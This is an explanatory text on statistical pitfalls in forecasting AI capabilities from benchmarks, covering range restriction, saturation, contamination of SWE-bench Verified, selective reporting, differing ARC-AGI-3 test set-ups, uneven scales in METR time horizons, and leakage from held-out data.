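Scores and outcomes that both rise over the years will correlate even if they are unrelated, so a forecaster should also compare models released close together. The correlation among these will almost certainly be lower, so the forecaster also needs to estimate how large a drop to expect.

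Suppose a score correlates at r with an outcome across several years of models. Among models released in one season, the standard deviation of the scores is only a fraction u of what it was across all the years. In the full data, the score accounts for r² of the variance in the outcome and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. Narrowing the range multiplies the first part by u² and leaves the second unchanged, so the expected correlation within the season is

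r' = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

For a correlation of 0.90 and a spread cut to 30%, this gives

r' = 0.27/√(0.19 + 0.073) ≈ 0.53

A fall from 0.90 to 0.53 is therefore not evidence against the score. If the correlation falls to about zero, the original figure came mainly from newer models having both higher scores and better outcomes. Ten models are too few to tell these cases apart, because a correlation of 0.53 then has a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.87. With twenty models, the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.79. The formula assumes a straight-line relation with the same scatter around the line at every score.

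Correlations from different benchmarks are also hard to compare when the benchmarks cover different ranges of models. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024. Because of their wider range, time horizons would probably correlate more strongly with almost any other measure, even if both benchmarks were equally good at comparing current models.

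### Saturation

Comparing only recent models makes saturation a bigger problem, because the best of them may have nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this on 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. Calling the result R, they defined a saturation index as

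S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index S is 1 when the top five models tie and close to 0 when the gap between their scores is much larger than the noise. Nearly half of the benchmarks (29) had an S of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the researchers estimated the noise. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the top five models score between 92% and 94% on a 400-question test. Treating it as a 20-question test gives the gap a standard error of 8.1 points and an index of 0.94. Using all 400 questions gives a standard error of 1.8 points and an index of 0.29, which they class as low. When the researchers switched to the actual numbers of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92),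 but 81.7% of them moved to a different band out of five.

The index also doesn't measure how close the models are to the ceiling. A benchmark on which the five best models all scored 30% would get a high value, although a better model could make it informative again. The order of the benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the claim that half of them are saturated.

Forecasters can spot saturation in their own data by checking whether the error ranges of the leading models overlap near the top of the scale. When they do, small scoring errors have a large effect on capability estimates. If a forecaster estimates capability by inverting the sigmoid, raising a score from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the estimate, but raising it from 97% to 98% adds 0.42. One wrongly marked question in a hundred therefore changes the estimate about ten times as much near the top of the scale as in the middle.

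It is hard to predict which benchmarks will stay useful. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping test questions private did not visibly protect against saturation, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation index itself depends on the number of questions. Benchmarks curated by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

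### Contamination and selective reporting

A benchmark can still distinguish between models but measure the wrong thing if developers have trained on its questions or answers, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case that affects many forecasts of programming ability. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

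OpenAI first audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that was not in the problem description, while others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI estimated earlier in *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solved all the problems except these would score 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 50 or so of the faulty problems. A strong model may pass such problems by guessing what the tests require or by remembering the published solutions.

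OpenAI found evidence of memorisation in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's written reasoning identified it using information from the software's later release history. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The fixes are short enough to memorise, averaging about 17 changed lines in the sample METR (2026) examined.

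OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. The questioning proves that all three models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder cases of prior exposure and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

Contamination that grows each year makes progress look faster than it is, even if it hardly affects how models rank. Zhu describes a price index based on benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998) but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. An error of that size would distort a forecast extrapolated from the index, though a buyer choosing between two models could ignore it.

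A benchmark score may be misleading if the model does much better on that benchmark than its other scores predict. Specialisation can also cause such a gap, as with Claude models in software, so the gap alone isn't proof. The evidence is stronger if the advantage disappears on new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

Published scores can also mislead because developers choose which ones to publish. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% in two results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement highlighted the higher score and gave no result for GDPval. This single case doesn't show how common selective reporting is, and the missing score may have an innocent explanation.

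Even honest testing produces inflated scores if developers publish only their best run. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five will be 3.5 points too high on average. A developer's scores are suspect if they are regularly higher than those of independent testers using the same set-up, or if a benchmark reported at one launch is missing from the next.

### Elicitation

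The two GPT-6 Astra scores come from different ways of running the same test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort.

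| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changed scores by up to 45 points in the standard set-up and only 3 in the adapted one. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted set-up (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026) and 70.3% with the standard one (ARC Prize results, quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

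Which score to use depends on the forecast. ARC Prize designed the standard set-up to compare models under the same conditions, and uses the adapted one to measure what a model can do with its developer's own tools. The adapted score is probably the better guide to what customers who use those tools can achieve.

Testing models under identical conditions can still favour some of them. According to The Decoder, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up because it lost its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for keeping that reasoning and summarising older context. ARC Prize replied that settings specific to one developer would make the comparison unfair.

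The worst mistake is to mix set-ups within one trend. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the best standard score rose by 55 points. A forecaster who compared Sol's standard score with Astra's adapted score would see a rise of 92 points, 37 of which came from the change of set-up. A jump in many models' scores on the date of a software upgrade would reveal the same problem. When Epoch AI improved its tools and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch AI therefore retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph.

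### Unequal steps on the scale

Even if testers always use the same set-up, equal gains in a score may not represent equal improvements. METR's standard method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. A simple version of METR's method is

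ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is a model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs, α is the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls with task length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), whose shape they estimated from the data.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take people half an hour were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore required much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

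METR had already grouped related tasks into 79 families. To test the new curve, Nguyen and Fithian divided these families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. The new estimates were more accurate in all twelve comparisons. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

A forecaster who ignored the flat stretch could be badly wrong. Suppose each doubling of task length adds 0.2 units of difficulty inside the flat stretch and 1 unit outside it, and AI ability rises by 3.3 units a year. The time horizon would rise from 3 to 30 minutes in about two and a half months, then take a year to reach 5 hours. A forecaster extrapolating from the first tenfold increase would expect the second to take only a fifth as long as it would. The best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so the flat stretch now mainly distorts estimates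 of past growth. But the curve could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than METR's current ones, which take people up to about 30 hours.

A forecaster can look for this fault by plotting each task's estimated difficulty against the time humans take to complete it. METR's published figures are more reliable as a measure of ability than of time. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability (α), the results almost matched METR's original time horizons.

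A broader objection is that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so benchmark scores can rank models but don't show how far apart they are in ability. Distances on the ECI, for example, depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows a sigmoid of the same basic shape. A different curve might fit the data about as well and keep nearly the same ranking, but change those distances.

Each extra minute of time horizon doesn't necessarily represent the same gain in ability. METR estimates time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. In hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is more than twice as large as all the progress before it, but it amounts to at least 1.7 doublings, compared with 6.2 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The time horizons alone aren't enough to determine which description is right.

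The objection matters little for a forecast that depends only on the order of the models, but much more for claims about the speed of progress. The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, but if the benchmarks introduced around then separated reasoning models unusually well, part of the acceleration could come from the ECI's scale.

A curve fitted from benchmark scores to an outcome, such as accepted code changes, can correct for uneven steps in the score scale, but only within the range of past models. A forecaster can test a forecast by stretching the scale, for instance by squaring every score, and fitting the curve again. If the forecast changes a lot, it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

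### Thin evidence behind the benchmark

A benchmark with good units can still measure the wrong ability, so the next step is to read how its developers justified it. Of the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. Some of that evidence was only a suggestion that the design better captured what users wanted. About 31% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is closer to what a forecaster of real-world impact needs.

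Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Suppose two models score 82% and 78% on a test with 100 questions. The 4-point difference has a standard error of 5.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The test would need about 800 questions for the difference to be twice its standard error, though comparing the models question by question could reduce that number.

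The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the review doesn't cover recent benchmarks of paid work such as GDPval. A benchmark may be valid even if its developers never showed that it is. The forecaster then has to find the evidence elsewhere, ideally by comparing scores with a real outcome. Zhu's two tests can show whether a benchmark adds to existing ones, but they can't replace that comparison. Comparing scores with the model's unaided work can't replace it either, because the scores may predict much less when people use the model.

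### Leakage from the held-out data

A final check is for leakage, which occurs when information from the held-out data gets into the prediction and makes the error look too small. The simplest case is a capability score that includes the benchmark it is supposed to predict. If a forecaster averages the standardised scores of ten uncorrelated benchmarks, the average will still correlate at 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each benchmark, because it contains that benchmark. With four benchmarks, the correlation would be 0.5.

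Even when the target benchmark is left out, the held-out models can influence the forecast if they helped to determine the weights of the other benchmarks. Forecasters should therefore recalculate everything without the held-out data, including the averages and standard deviations used to standardise the scores. Zhu left out one group of models at a time, recalculated without it, and applied the resulting weights to that group. If the error rises sharply after this correction, the earlier result depended on this leakage.

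Near-copies in the test data can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Zhu's 96 configurations included some models at several reasoning settings, so a formula could be fitted to one setting and tested on another setting of the same model. When Zhu repeated the comparison with 89 distinct models, the advantage of three factors over the mean score was almost unchanged (0.038, compared with 0.037 before), so near-copies don't explain it. Nguyen and Fithian held out whole families of tasks to avoid the same problem, since success on one task often goes with success on a similar one.

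Information can also leak through the forecaster's choice of formula. Someone who tries twenty formulas on the same held-out models and keeps the best has in effect used those models to fit the forecast. Forecasters can prevent this by publishing the formula before the next models come out, as Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did in 2024.
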